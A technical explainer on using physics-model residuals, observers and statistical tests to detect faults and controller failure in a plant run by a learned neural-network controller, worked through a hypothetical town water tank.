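# Physics-model residuals as independent detectors of learned controller failure

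## What is a physics-model residual, and what is it meant to detect?

A residual is the difference between what a sensor on a physical system measures and what a model of that system predicts it will measure. Aerospace engineers began using residuals in the 1970s to find failed sensors and actuators in flight, and the method later spread to factories and power plants. If the model consists of physical laws, the check doesn't need a second sensor or a library of past failures. In some systems the controller is now a neural network, which can send harmful commands even when every pump, valve and sensor works as designed. It is not obvious whether residuals, which were designed to find broken parts, can also detect this kind of failure.

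### The tank and its mass balance

As a hypothetical example, a small town draws water through a pipe from a tank with vertical walls and a floor of 100 square metres. A pump fills the tank. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. This plant has two sensors, a level gauge and a flow meter on the outgoing pipe. The gauge is read once a minute, and its readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The pump is the only actuator, the device that acts on the plant. Every minute, a controller takes in the level and the outflow and sends the pump a command for how much inflow to deliver, in cubic metres a second. Its task is to hold the level near 3 metres. The tank overflows at 4 metres.

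The state of a plant is the present information needed to predict what it will do next, given the future flows. For the tank, the level is enough. The controller and tank form a feedback loop because each command changes the level, which is part of the controller's next input. The controller is learned, meaning that its rule for choosing commands came from fitting a neural network to data or from trial and error in training, rather than from an engineer.

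The tank itself obeys a rule that anyone can write down. Over 60 seconds the volume of water changes by 60 times the difference between inflow and outflow, and that volume spreads over 100 square metres, so in metres

next level = level + 0.6 × (inflow − outflow).

This mass balance is the plant model, a set of physics equations that predict the plant's behaviour from its state and the commands. The residual is the measured level minus the level that the balance predicts from the previous reading, the commanded inflow and the metered outflow. Suppose the gauge reads 3.000 m, the command is 0.25 and the town draws 0.20. The balance predicts 3.030 m a minute later. If the gauge then reads 3.026 m, the residual is −4 mm. This is normal, because each residual depends on two noisy readings and scatters by about 7 mm even in a healthy tank.

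If the pump delivers only half of the commanded flow, the level drops to 2.955 m while the prediction is still 3.030 m. The residual is then −75 mm, about ten times the usual scatter. A leak of 0.125 cubic metres a second, or an outflow meter that reads too low by that amount, would produce the same residual. One residual can therefore show that something in the balance is wrong, but not which part. To tell faults apart, engineers can run a bank of residual generators, one for each fault, as *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes.

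Some faults do not affect the residual. A gauge that has read 10 cm too high since it was installed does not disturb the balance, because the balance uses only changes in level and the offset cancels. A fault is undetectable in this sense if a healthy plant under the same model could produce the same measurements.

### Equations in place of duplicate sensors

The traditional way to find a failed sensor is to install more of them. With three level gauges, a majority vote identifies the wrong one. With two, a disagreement shows only that one has failed, as the MIT engineer Alan Willsky pointed out in a lecture in AGARD's *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), a volume from NATO's aerospace research advisory group. Extra sensors also add weight, wiring and cost, which matters more in an aircraft than beside a water tank. Analytical redundancy avoids the extra sensors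 by checking a sensor or component against equations that link it to other measurements. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, held that every failure detection method relies on redundancy, meaning relations among the measured variables. The expected agreement between two gauges on one tank is such a relation. The mass balance is another, but it links readings from successive minutes.

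The idea grew out of aerospace work, much of it at MIT. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by NASA, noted that when there are no duplicate data, comparison with a reliable model might expose a discrepancy. His "detection filter" uses the commands and sensor readings to compute what the readings should be if nothing has failed. The difference between the expected and actual readings is the error signal, and he chose the filter's coefficients so that particular failures would push this signal in recognisable directions. Willsky surveyed the field in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), and the approach was soon applied to a real aircraft, NASA's F-8, which was flown through a digital computer. Chow, Willsky and colleagues (1976), in *Dual redundant sensor FDI techniques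 applied to the NASA F8C DFBW aircraft*, used the difference between two like sensors to detect a failure and physical relations among unlike instruments to identify the failed sensor. A 1978 NASA report, *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification*, describes successful trials on a simulator and on telemetry from a test flight into which engineers had injected sensor failures.

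The F-8 engineers did not trust all their equations equally. In his AGARD lecture, Willsky described two ways to check an accelerometer. The first uses kinematics, the geometry of motion, to predict the accelerometer's reading from measured speed, angle of attack and sideslip, with errors due to wind, misaligned instruments and imperfect knowledge of the aircraft's orientation. The second computes the acceleration from the forces on the aircraft, using altitude, thrust and the positions of the control surfaces, and is much less certain. So the engineers used the kinematic relation for accelerometer failures of every type and size, and the force relation only to catch large ones quickly. The tank's balance likewise depends on both a nearly exact relation, conservation of water, and a much weaker assumption, that the pump delivers the commanded flow.

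A learned dynamics model, fitted to records of states and commands, can also yield a residual, because it predicts the next state. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (Cao, Niazi and colleagues, 2023) notes that such data-driven methods have gained popularity over the past decade, although the data can be difficult and costly to obtain. Physical models keep one advantage, which *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* explains. Fault diagnosis needs predictions that hold over a broad range, because a fault may be large. The water balance holds even at an outflow that nobody has recorded, whereas a fitted model may not.

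Grey-box models lie between the two. Their equations come from physics, and data supply the coefficients or missing terms. An operator who estimated the factor 0.6 from a month of readings, instead of from the tank's drawings, would have a grey-box model. All of these models differ somewhat from the plant they describe. Plant-model error is the difference between a plant model and the healthy plant, and it excludes sensor noise and faults. Drawings that overstate the tank's floor area would cause it, as would a pump that falls slightly short of its command at high speed.

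### A failure in the part that Beard presumed sound

Beard's filter had to detect actuator failures, sensor failures, and changes in the plant's dynamics. He treated all of these as events in the plant, assumed that data processing was completely reliable, and left the feedback loop out of the detection problem. That was reasonable for a control law that engineers had derived and could inspect. It is less reasonable for a learned controller, because the rule that produces the commands may now be the most likely part to fail.

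The learned controller can fail without warning. Suppose that in all the training data the town drew between 0.1 and 0.3 cubic metres a second, and that one night a large fire pushes the draw to 0.5. The pump could match it. But a neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions that returns a number for any input. Suppose it returns 0.3, the highest command in its training data. The level then falls by 12 cm a minute, and the tank, full to its usual 3 metres, is empty in 25 minutes. No component has broken and no error message has appeared. An ordinary controller network attaches no measure of uncertainty to its output, so the command of 0.3 looks the same as one based on ten thousand similar minutes of training data.

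Controller failure occurs when the controller's commands lead the plant to break a safety limit or miss its task, whether or not any component is broken. It is easily confused with a plant fault, where a component departs from its intended behaviour, and with an unfamiliar state, where conditions lie outside the training data. Either can occur without a controller failure. If the pump wears and delivers only 80 per cent of each command, the controller may command more and keep the level steady. If the town draws 0.5 for the first time, the network may still extrapolate well and command 0.5. Controller failure can also occur without either. With the level at 3.9 metres and an ordinary draw of 0.2, a network that fits its training data badly under those conditions might command 0.4 and overflow the tank within a minute, even though the equipment is sound and the controller met similar conditions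 many times in training.

Beard also distinguished information about events, meaning what has changed in the system, from information about performance, meaning how well the system does its job. His detection filter, like the tank's residual, supplies the first kind, but controller failure is a performance problem. The tank and the balance receive the same command, so a healthy tank that carries out a terrible command can leave a residual near zero. A residual can warn of controller failure only when the failure comes with or results from a mismatch between plant and model. How often that happens is an empirical question that depends on why the controller fails.

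### Novelty detectors

The usual alternative to a physics model is a novelty detector, which is fitted only to normal data and raises an alarm when new data look unlike them. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. For the tank, the input might be each minute's level, outflow and command. The middle layer has too few numbers to copy everything, so the network mainly learns patterns that recur in normal operation. It reproduces familiar inputs almost exactly but usually distorts unfamiliar ones, and the size of the distortion, called the reconstruction error, serves as the alarm signal.

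During the fire, the draw of 0.5 is far outside the training range, so the autoencoder's reconstruction error should jump, while the residual stays near zero because the water still balances. With the pump at half strength, the residual is −75 mm, but an autoencoder that takes one minute at a time receives no unusual input, because a level of 3.0 metres, a draw of 0.20 and a command of 0.25 are each ordinary, as is their combination. An autoencoder given several consecutive minutes might learn the water balance from the data, at least within the range of conditions on which it was trained, so the difference between the two detectors may be smaller than this example suggests.

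Such comparisons often use two measures, the false alarm rate and AUROC. The false alarm rate is either the share of healthy samples on which a detector raises an alarm or the number of such alarms per unit of time, and the two versions can differ considerably. In simulations of the F-8 aircraft, Bueno, Chow and colleagues, in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, found that one bad data point could set off several false alarms, so they also counted distinct detections. This mattered because a system that reorganizes its control logic after every alarm would make many unnecessary changes if many of the alarms were false. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal sample a higher score than a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold,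 so it is useful for comparing detectors but less informative about how often a detector would raise false alarms in operation.

Whether to put a residual check beside a learned controller depends mainly on what residuals catch that novelty detectors miss, and on how much plant-model error limits them. If residuals add only the detection of broken pumps and drifting gauges, the check is still worth having, but it provides little information about the controller. The balance for a plain tank is about as reliable as a plant model gets. For an engine or a power network, the gap between the model and the healthy plant may be larger than the effect of the failure the check is meant to detect.

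## How is a residual computed and turned into an alarm?

Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided failure detection into two stages: generating residuals and deciding what they mean. For the town tank the first stage is easy, because a gauge reads the plant's only state and one line of arithmetic predicts the next reading. An aircraft or a power network has many states, and no sensor measures most of them. Engineers therefore often start from a general description, the linear state-space model:

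x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + F f(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + G f(k) + v(k)

Here k is the sample number, x is the list of states, u the known inputs and y the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C come from the physics of the plant. f represents the faults and is zero in a healthy plant, while F and G determine which states and sensors each fault disturbs. w is the random disturbance to the plant, and v is the random sensor error.

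For the tank, x is the level, and A and C both equal 1. The known inputs are the commanded inflow and the metered outflow, with coefficients 0.6 and −0.6. A leak enters through F as an unmetered outflow, and an offset in the gauge enters through G. We assume for now that the outflow meter has no error and that a healthy pump delivers exactly the commanded inflow. Then w is zero, and the only noise is the gauge's 5 mm.

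### Parity relations

The obstacle in the general case is that nobody knows x. A parity relation removes it by combining readings from several moments. Take a window of p + 1 consecutive readings from a healthy plant without noise. The first reading is C x, where x is now the state at the start of the window. The next is C A x plus the effect of the first input, the one after that is C A² x plus the effects of two inputs, and so on. Stacking the readings in one column gives

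Y = O x + H U

where Y contains the readings, U the inputs, O the blocks C, CA, CA² and so on, and H the effect of each input on each later reading. The engineer then looks for a row of weights W such that W O = 0. Multiplying by W eliminates the unknown state and leaves a residual made entirely of known quantities:

r = W (Y − H U).

For the tank, two readings are enough. The starting level appears in both with weight 1, so O is a column of two ones, and the weights −1 and 1 cancel the starting level. The residual is the second reading minus the first, minus 0.6 × (inflow − outflow), which is the mass balance again.

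Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, traces the term to a 1977 paper by Potter and Suman, who compared sensor readings taken at the same instant. Chow and Willsky extended the idea to relations across time. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, pointed out that engineers can rearrange each relation into a "synthetic measurement", a calculated value for one sensor to compare with its actual reading.

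Without unknown disturbances, the number of independent relations is the number of readings in the window minus the number of states, provided the readings are enough to work out the state. Five readings of the tank's level therefore give four relations. Each unmeasured disturbance reduces this number, because W must cancel its effect as well. If the town removed its outflow meter, the draw would be a new unknown every minute and no relation would remain. Gustafsson (2005) showed in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* that a relation is sure to exist if there are more sensors than unknown disturbances and the window is long enough.

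The term H U subtracts the effect of the commands, so even a bad command leaves the residual near zero if a healthy tank carries it out.

### Observers and Kalman filters

An observer is a copy of the plant model that runs alongside the plant and takes a correction from each new reading:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + K (y(k) − C x̂(k))

The residual is the prediction error y − C x̂, where the hat marks an estimate. The gain K sets how strongly each error corrects the estimate. Beard's detection filter is an observer of this type.

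With K = 1, the tank's observer restarts from the latest reading every minute, so its residual is the one-minute mass balance. With K = 0.2, the estimate depends on many past readings, so the gauge errors partly average out and the healthy residual scatters by 5.3 mm instead of 7.1 mm. A leak of 0.01 cubic metres a second lowers the level by 6 mm a minute more than the model predicts. With K = 0.2, the residual is −6 mm after one minute and −10.8 mm after two, and it settles at −30 mm, where each minute's correction equals the 6 mm lost to the leak.

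A gauge fault, by contrast, produces a residual that fades. If the gauge suddenly begins to read 100 mm too high, the residual jumps to 100 mm. With K = 0.2 it then shrinks by a fifth every minute as the estimate moves to the false level, and with K = 1 it lasts for a single reading. Nyberg calls a fault strongly detectable if it leaves a lasting effect on the residual when the fault is constant, and shows that this depends on the plant and its sensors rather than on the design of the residual. The tank's gauge offset is detectable but not strongly detectable, because any weights that cancel the level also cancel a constant offset. An alarm that does not respond to the offset in the first few minutes will not respond to it later.

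A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimises the variance of the estimation error, given the sizes of w and v. Engineers call its prediction errors innovations. If the model and the noise levels are right, the innovations of a healthy plant are independent from one sample to the next and have a known covariance, which makes them convenient for statistical tests. On the idealised tank, the best gain shrinks towards zero because, with exact flows, each new gauge reading improves the estimate less than the last. In practice, engineers usually assume some disturbance, which keeps the gain above zero.

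The choice between these designs matters less than their notation suggests. Gustafsson shows that, when there are no unknown disturbances, the Kalman filter's prediction errors over a window reduce to a parity residual, and he calls the two methods more or less equivalent. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2004) likewise reports that parity equations give approximately the same results as observers designed on the plant's outputs and are simpler to build.

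Real plants are rarely linear. For example, a tank that drains through a hole loses water at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. The usual remedy is the extended Kalman filter, which uses a linear approximation of the nonlinear equations around the latest estimate and recalculates that approximation at every step. But Nyberg and Frisk (2020) warn in their university textbook, *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, that the theory for nonlinear plants is less complete than the linear theory.

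### Parameter estimation

Instead of comparing readings with predictions, an engineer can repeatedly fit the model's coefficients to recent data and check whether they have moved. For the tank, suppose the pump delivers a fraction g of each command and a leak takes away an unknown flow q:

level change = 0.6 × (g × command − outflow − q)

In a healthy tank g is 1 and q is 0. The equation is linear in the unknowns, so it fits the standard form y = φθ + v, where θ lists the unknown coefficients and φ the known quantities that multiply them. Least squares then gives the estimate

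θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ ΦᵀY

where Φ and Y stack the values of φ and y from many minutes. The distance between θ̂ and its healthy value does the job of the residual.

This method can separate faults that look the same in any one minute, but only if the commands vary. At a constant command of 0.25, a pump that delivers 96 per cent falls short by 0.01, which no amount of data can distinguish from a leak of 0.01. If the command moves between 0.1 and 0.3, the pump's shortfall moves between 0.004 and 0.012 while the leak stays at 0.01. Engineers call this variation in the command "excitation". A good controller tends to provide little of it, because it holds the command nearly still on a quiet night. Isermann therefore recommends using only parity equations while the input is roughly constant, and applying a short test signal after an alarm to identify the fault.

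He also distinguishes two kinds of fault to explain when parameter estimation is worth the extra effort. An additive fault, such as a sensor offset, adds something to a signal, and parity equations suit it. A multiplicative fault, such as the worn pump, changes a coefficient, so its effect grows with the input, and parameter estimation is the better tool. Nyberg and Frisk show this advantage with a one-line model whose coefficient drifts from its healthy value of 1. At the same false alarm probability of 0.3 per cent, a test on the estimated coefficient detected every size of drift more often than a test on the sum of squared prediction errors.

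### Which equations are redundant, and where is the fault?

When a plant model has hundreds of equations, nobody can spot the useful combinations by eye. Structural analysis finds them from a table that records only which variables appear in which equations. Any set with more equations than unknowns contains redundancy, so the engineer can solve for the unknowns with all but one of the equations and use the last as a check. A standard algorithm, the Dulmage-Mendelsohn decomposition, separates out the part of the model with this redundancy. It needs no coefficients, so engineers can run it before they have an accurate model, and can even use it to decide where to put the sensors.

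The tank has four equations: the water balance, the pump delivering its command, the outflow meter reading the outflow, and the gauge reading the level. The unknowns are the true inflow, the true outflow and the level. That leaves one equation to spare, and so one residual. Dropping any equation leaves no surplus at all, so the residual depends on all four and cannot show which of them has failed. Now suppose the town also installs a flow meter on the pump's outlet. The fifth equation creates smaller redundant sets, and three different residuals become possible:

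| Fault | Command minus inflow meter | Balance using inflow meter | Balance using command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | shifts | near zero | shifts |
| Inflow meter | shifts | shifts | near zero |
| Leak, outflow meter or gauge | near zero | shifts | shifts |

Each fault leaves a pattern of shifted residuals, and the engineer locates the fault by looking for equations that all of those residuals share. The last row still covers three faults, and separating them would take another sensor or the fitting over time described above.

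Jung, in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019), tried this on a simulation of two connected tanks with eight equations and four sensors. He assumed that the engineer knows which variables affect which but not the formulas, so he built seven residuals from redundant sets and fitted a neural network to each unknown formula, using only fault-free data. When he simulated a leak in the upper tank, two residuals shifted clearly. The two equations they shared were that tank's water balance, which the leak affected, and the equation for the sensor on its outflow. A third residual should have shifted but didn't, possibly because its model was too inaccurate. When he blocked the outlet of the lower tank, the residuals that shifted again shared the equation the fault affected and one sensor equation. Another residual jumped briefly and then returned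 to normal. If a test had caught that jump, it would have ruled out the sensor equation. The structure therefore gives the pattern to expect from perfect residuals, but real ones may show only part of it.

Noise makes the pattern of residuals a less reliable guide to which fault has occurred. *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, by Gustafsson, describes a simulated electric motor in which two residuals identified a voltage fault and a speed-sensor fault perfectly when the sensors had no noise. A small amount of noise made the same diagnosis almost random. Gustafsson instead treats the residuals as coordinates of a point, rescales them so that the noise is equal in every direction, and picks the fault whose expected direction makes the smallest angle with the point. He calculated that, for faults of a standard size and a window of only two readings, this rule would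 mistake one fault for the other in about 0.5 per cent of cases. Longer windows quickly reduced the figure.

An observer feeds every sensor's error into one shared estimate. Cao and colleagues found that a bad sensor can therefore produce a large residual at a healthy one, so the largest residual need not mark the faulty sensor. They instead looked at how abruptly each residual changed, but this method has trouble with faults that develop smoothly. Douglas, Speyer and colleagues (1995) had a related problem with a simulated automated car in *Fault Detection and Identification with Application to Advanced Vehicle Control Systems*. One filter could cover only a few faults, so they divided seven sensors and two actuators among four filters. But a brake fault also disturbs a filter designed for the engine sensors, and the direction of the resulting residual is meaningless. They reasoned that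 if only one fault occurs at a time, the system can disregard any filter whose residuals point to two or more faults.

Engineers can also combine methods. Isermann describes a valve that regulates cabin pressure in a passenger aircraft, driven by one electric motor with a second on standby. To determine when to switch motors, the system fitted three motor coefficients and calculated four parity residuals. Together, these formed patterns that distinguished ten faults, and each round of calculation took about 8 milliseconds on a small microcontroller.

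### A leak lost in the noise

The simplest decision rule raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a fixed threshold J. If the residual of a healthy plant follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, 0.27 per cent of healthy samples exceed a threshold of 3σ. Douglas and colleagues note that engineers can also set the threshold by experiment, balancing false alarms against missed alarms. They may also raise it to allow for plant-model error, which the idealised tank does not have.

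The one-minute residual contains two gauge errors, one from each reading, so its standard deviation is 5 × √2 = 7.1 mm and its 3σ threshold is 21.2 mm. If the tank leaks 0.01 cubic metres a second, about 860 cubic metres a day, the controller makes up the loss by commanding more inflow, so an operator watching the level would notice little. The leak shifts the one-minute residual by −6 mm, which is less than one standard deviation, and the residual crosses the threshold in fewer than 2 per cent of minutes.

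Summing the residuals makes the leak easier to detect. Each residual is the latest gauge error minus the previous one, plus the effect of the leak. Over N minutes, each intermediate error is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last errors remain. The noise in the sum is therefore still 7.1 mm, while the leak contributes 6N mm. On average, the sum is 18 mm after three minutes and 24 mm after four, when it passes the threshold. Noise can still hide the leak, so the chance of an alarm is about 65 per cent at the fourth minute and 98 per cent by the sixth.

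If the noise were independent from one minute to the next, it would grow with the square root of N, and detecting the same leak would take 13 minutes. The cancellation requires exact flows, because flow meter errors do not cancel in the sum. With exact flows, even a leak ten times smaller becomes detectable after 36 minutes.

### Chi-square and CUSUM tests

When there are several residuals, the chi-square test combines them into one number. With the residuals in a column r and their healthy covariance in a matrix S, the statistic is

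T = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

In a healthy plant with normally distributed noise, T follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals, so the threshold for any false alarm rate can be read from chi-square tables. For a single residual, T is (r/σ)², and a threshold of 9 is equivalent to the 3σ rule. For two residuals, Gustafsson gives the probability of a false alarm as e^(−h²/2), where h is the radius of the circle that the scaled residuals must leave to raise an alarm. Keeping the 3σ rule's false alarm rate of 0.27 per cent then requires a radius of 3.44 rather than 3.

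The covariance in the formula matters because neighbouring residuals share a gauge reading. Noise therefore tends to push them in opposite directions, whereas a leak pushes them all the same way. For the tank's last four one-minute residuals, T averages 4 when the tank is healthy and 18.4 once a leak has run for four minutes, against a threshold of 16.3 for the same 0.27 per cent false-alarm rate. If an engineer treated the four residuals as independent, dividing each by its own standard deviation and adding the squares, the leak would raise the average only from 4 to 6.9.

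Neither rule accumulates evidence for longer than its window. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total:

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + |r(k)| − ν)

The alarm sounds when the total g exceeds a threshold. The drift ν is roughly the residual's usual size, so the total keeps returning to zero in a healthy plant and rises after a fault. Nyberg and Frisk derive a sharper version for a fault of known size. If the fault moves the residual's average from 0 to θ, each new residual adds (θ/σ²)(r − θ/2) to the total. Because the time of the fault is unknown, the total reflects the fault time that best explains the data.

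For the tank's leak θ is −6 mm, and rescaling the total to millimetres gives the rule g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) − r(k) − 3). The leak then raises g by 3 mm a minute, so g reaches 21.2 mm after about seven minutes, three minutes later than the plain sum. The derivation assumes independent samples, but the tank's residuals are not independent. A CUSUM is more useful where noise accumulates and the right window length is not known in advance. A leak below 0.005 cubic metres a second lowers the level by less than the subtracted 3 mm each minute, so the total does not build up. Using |r| instead of the signed residual would weaken the test here, because gauge errors of opposite sign would no longer cancel.

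### The price of false alarms

The tank produces 1,440 residual values a day. With a 3σ threshold, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside it by chance, which makes 3.9 false alarms a day. The three residuals in the table above would together give nearly 12 a day if all of them had normal noise and 3σ thresholds, and few operators would keep responding to that many. The CUSUM above detects only falling levels and gives about one false alarm every two days, compared with about two a day for a 3σ threshold on falls alone.

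To get one false alarm a year, the chance per sample must fall to one in 525,600, which raises the threshold to about 4.8σ, or 34 mm. This threshold reduces false alarms more than a thousandfold and delays detection of the tank leak by only two minutes, since the leak's summed residual reaches 36 mm after six minutes instead of four. The drawback is greater when the alarm must come from a single one-minute residual, as with a sudden pipe burst, because the smallest leak that reaches the threshold in one minute grows from 0.035 to 0.057 cubic metres a second.

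The figure of one a year also assumes that the normal distribution holds far out in its tails, which is hard to check. Gustafsson supports the assumption with measurements from a small motion sensor, whose errors fit the bell curve well on all nine channels, but a histogram mostly shows the middle of the distribution. Nyberg and Frisk suggest estimating error rates by simulation where the formulas fail, with perhaps 100,000 runs. An event with a probability of one in 525,600 would occur about 0.2 times on average in that many runs, too few to estimate its rate. If the tank's gauge glitches once a month for some electrical reason, the true rate will be at least twelve a year, whatever rate was calculated from the threshold.

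A glitch that makes a single reading 50 mm too high produces one residual of about +50 mm and then one of about −50 mm, while a leak pushes every residual downwards. A rule that waits for a second residual beyond the threshold in the same direction would reject the glitch, but it would delay the alarm by one minute.

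## Which failures of a learned controller show up in a residual?

A learned controller can fail because the pump has worn, a gauge sends it false readings, or its own rule returns a bad command. Residuals respond well to worn pumps and to many false readings. They do not respond to a bad command that a healthy plant carries out, whatever the filter or threshold, because the command drops out of the equations.

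### Why the command cancels

An observer adds B u to its estimate at every step, just as the plant model adds B u to the state. Let e be the estimation error, x − x̂. Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives

e(k+1) = (A − K C) e(k) + (F − K G) f(k) + w(k) − K v(k)

r(k) = C e(k) + G f(k) + v(k)

The subtraction cancels B u, which appears in both equations, and leaves the faults, the disturbances and the sensor errors. The result does not depend on how the controller chose u. A good controller, a badly trained one and a random number generator would all produce the same residual if the noise were the same.

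Suppose the tank is at 3.000 m with a draw of 0.20, and the gauge reads 2 mm high and then 3 mm low. The first reading is 3.002. A command of 0.20 keeps the true level at 3.000, so the balance predicts 3.002 and the gauge reads 2.997. A command of 0.40 raises the true level to 3.120, so the balance predicts 3.122 and the gauge reads 3.117. The residual is −5 mm in both cases, although the larger command would overflow the tank in less than nine minutes.

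Designers of fault detectors want this cancellation. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, requires that the residual stay at zero for arbitrary commands when there are no faults or noise, and notes that a designer can always achieve this for linear plants. Otherwise the residual would move whenever the pump changed speed and raise false alarms. But a bad command also reaches the detector as part of u, so the design cancels its effect too. Extra sensors don't help, because the reading from an inflow meter on the pump, for example, would match a bad command as well as a good one.

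For nonlinear plants the cancellation is slightly weaker. *A Novel Observer-Centric Approach for Detecting Faults in Islanded AC Microgrids* (2022) studies small power networks that run apart from the main grid. The command enters its error equation only through the difference φ(x, u) − φ(x̂, u), where φ is the nonlinear part of the model. This difference is zero for any command u when the estimate x̂ equals the true state x, so the command can enlarge or shrink an existing estimation error but cannot create one.

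A large residual must therefore come from something else: a plant that no longer matches its model, a false reading, or a state outside the range that the equations describe.

### A worn pump behind a steady level

If the pump wears until it delivers 80 per cent of each command, the tank receives 0.8 u while the balance still uses u. The two copies no longer cancel, leaving 0.6 × (0.8 − 1) × u, or −0.12 u metres. At a command of 0.25 that is −30 mm every minute, which takes the residual past the 3σ threshold of 21.2 mm in nearly nine minutes out of ten. *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013) derives the same result for plants with several actuators, showing that the command appears in the error equation only after multiplication by the actuator's loss of effectiveness. This term is zero when the actuator is healthy or the command is zero, so wear does not show up in the residual while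 the pump is switched off.

The level gauge gives little evidence either. With a draw of 0.20, a controller that responds to a falling level will raise its command until it reaches 0.25. The worn pump then delivers 0.20 and the level stays near 3 metres. Engineers call this masking, because feedback that compensates for a fault hides it from anyone who watches only the controlled quantity. It also happens in larger systems, such as the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a case in which the temperature of the cooling water entering a condenser suddenly changes. The control loops return the temperature in the separator, another unit of the plant, to normal in about 10 hours, although the disturbance persists.

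*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) tests three observers on a helicopter model under feedback control, and they detected all three faults, although the paper says that feedback makes faults harder to detect in general. The observers received the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings. For the tank, feedback makes the fault easier to detect. If the command stayed at 0.20, the worn pump would give a residual of −24 mm and the level would fall by 24 mm a minute. With feedback, the level holds steady and the residual grows to −30 mm, because the controller drives the worn pump harder.

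Larger commands don't always make a fault easier to detect, though. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) uses an alarm threshold that rises with the size of the command, because uncertainty about the actuator's effect does too. Allowing for a 5 per cent error in the pump's delivery would raise the tank's threshold by 7.5 mm at a command of 0.25 and by 15 mm at 0.50. The effect of the worn pump rises four times as fast as this allowance, so larger commands make the wear easier to detect, but a leak of 0.01 cubic metres a second adds 6 mm to the residual at any command and so becomes harder to detect.

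A novelty detector that takes one minute of data at a time would find nothing unusual, as with the pump at half strength. In a healthy tank, a command of 0.25 for an hour at a draw of 0.20 always raises the level, so a detector needs both the commands and some memory. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that has both. It predicts the next sample of the Tennessee Eastman process from earlier ones, and its inputs include 11 commands and 41 sensor measurements.

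Logs usually record the command but not what the actuator did with it. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) reproduced this in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, where they simulated stuck actuators under controllers trained by trial and error and gave their detectors only the commanded action. A residual doesn't need a record of what the actuator did, because it measures the mismatch between the recorded command and the plant's response.

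Masking does harm even before anything breaks. *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* (2013) lists late detection of developing failures, loss of control and excessive fuel use. Masking can also end abruptly. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes controllers that hold a system at its equilibrium while its stability deteriorates, until instability suddenly becomes apparent. Suppose the tank's network never commands more than 0.30, the highest value in its training data. The worn pump can then deliver at most 0.24. One evening the town draws 0.30, as it has many times before, and the level falls by 36 mm a minute, emptying the tank in less than an hour and a half. The residual had been well below zero ever since the pump wore, but an operator who watched the level would call this a sudden controller failure.

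### A false reading

A sound rule can produce a harmful command if its inputs are wrong. The residual is computed from the same inputs, and how clearly it responds depends on which sensor fails and how.

An outflow meter that reads 0.05 too low is easy to detect. The balance uses the metered outflow every minute, so the error adds −30 mm to every residual for as long as it lasts. A sudden offset in the level gauge, by contrast, disturbs the one-minute balance only once. If the gauge begins to read 1.2 m too low, the residual is about −1,200 mm for one minute and then returns to its usual few millimetres. After that, the measurements are identical to those of a healthy tank holding 1.8 m of water.

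The controller fills the tank, as it should if the level were 1.8 m. If it commands 0.30 against a draw of 0.20, the true level reaches the rim in 17 minutes, when the gauge reads 2.8 m and the controller is still adding water. The residual is clearly large only once, at the start of those 17 minutes. A rule that rejects glitches by waiting for a second large residual in the same direction would discard this one. A better rule would check for the opposite residual that follows a glitch, and treat the shift as real if none comes.

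Faults that are detectable but not strongly detectable are common in plants that accumulate something over time, such as water in a tank, though Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* gives an example without accumulation.

A gradual gauge drift doesn't even produce a pulse. Suppose the gauge's reading falls a further 1 mm below the true level every minute. Each residual shifts by −1 mm, just as it would with a leak of 0.0017 cubic metres a second. The controller adds an extra 0.0017 cubic metres a second in both cases, so every reading and command is the same. With a leak, the true level stays at 3 metres and the town loses about 144 cubic metres of water a day. With a drifting gauge, the true level rises by 1 mm a minute and the tank overflows after about 17 hours. With exact flow readings, the running sum of the residuals would pass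 even the strict threshold of 34 mm in about 34 minutes, leaving the operators most of a day to act. They would still need to look into the tank to find out which problem they had.

The gauge's drift is detectable only because the model allows no unmetered loss that could explain it. Suppose the engineers know that an old valve drips, and they let the model include an unmetered loss of up to 0.002 cubic metres a second. A healthy tank could then produce the same measurements as a tank with a drifting gauge, so the drift would be undetectable. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Nyberg and Varga, 2017) gives a similar general condition, that a fault is detectable only if its effect on the measurements differs from any effect that unknown disturbances could produce.

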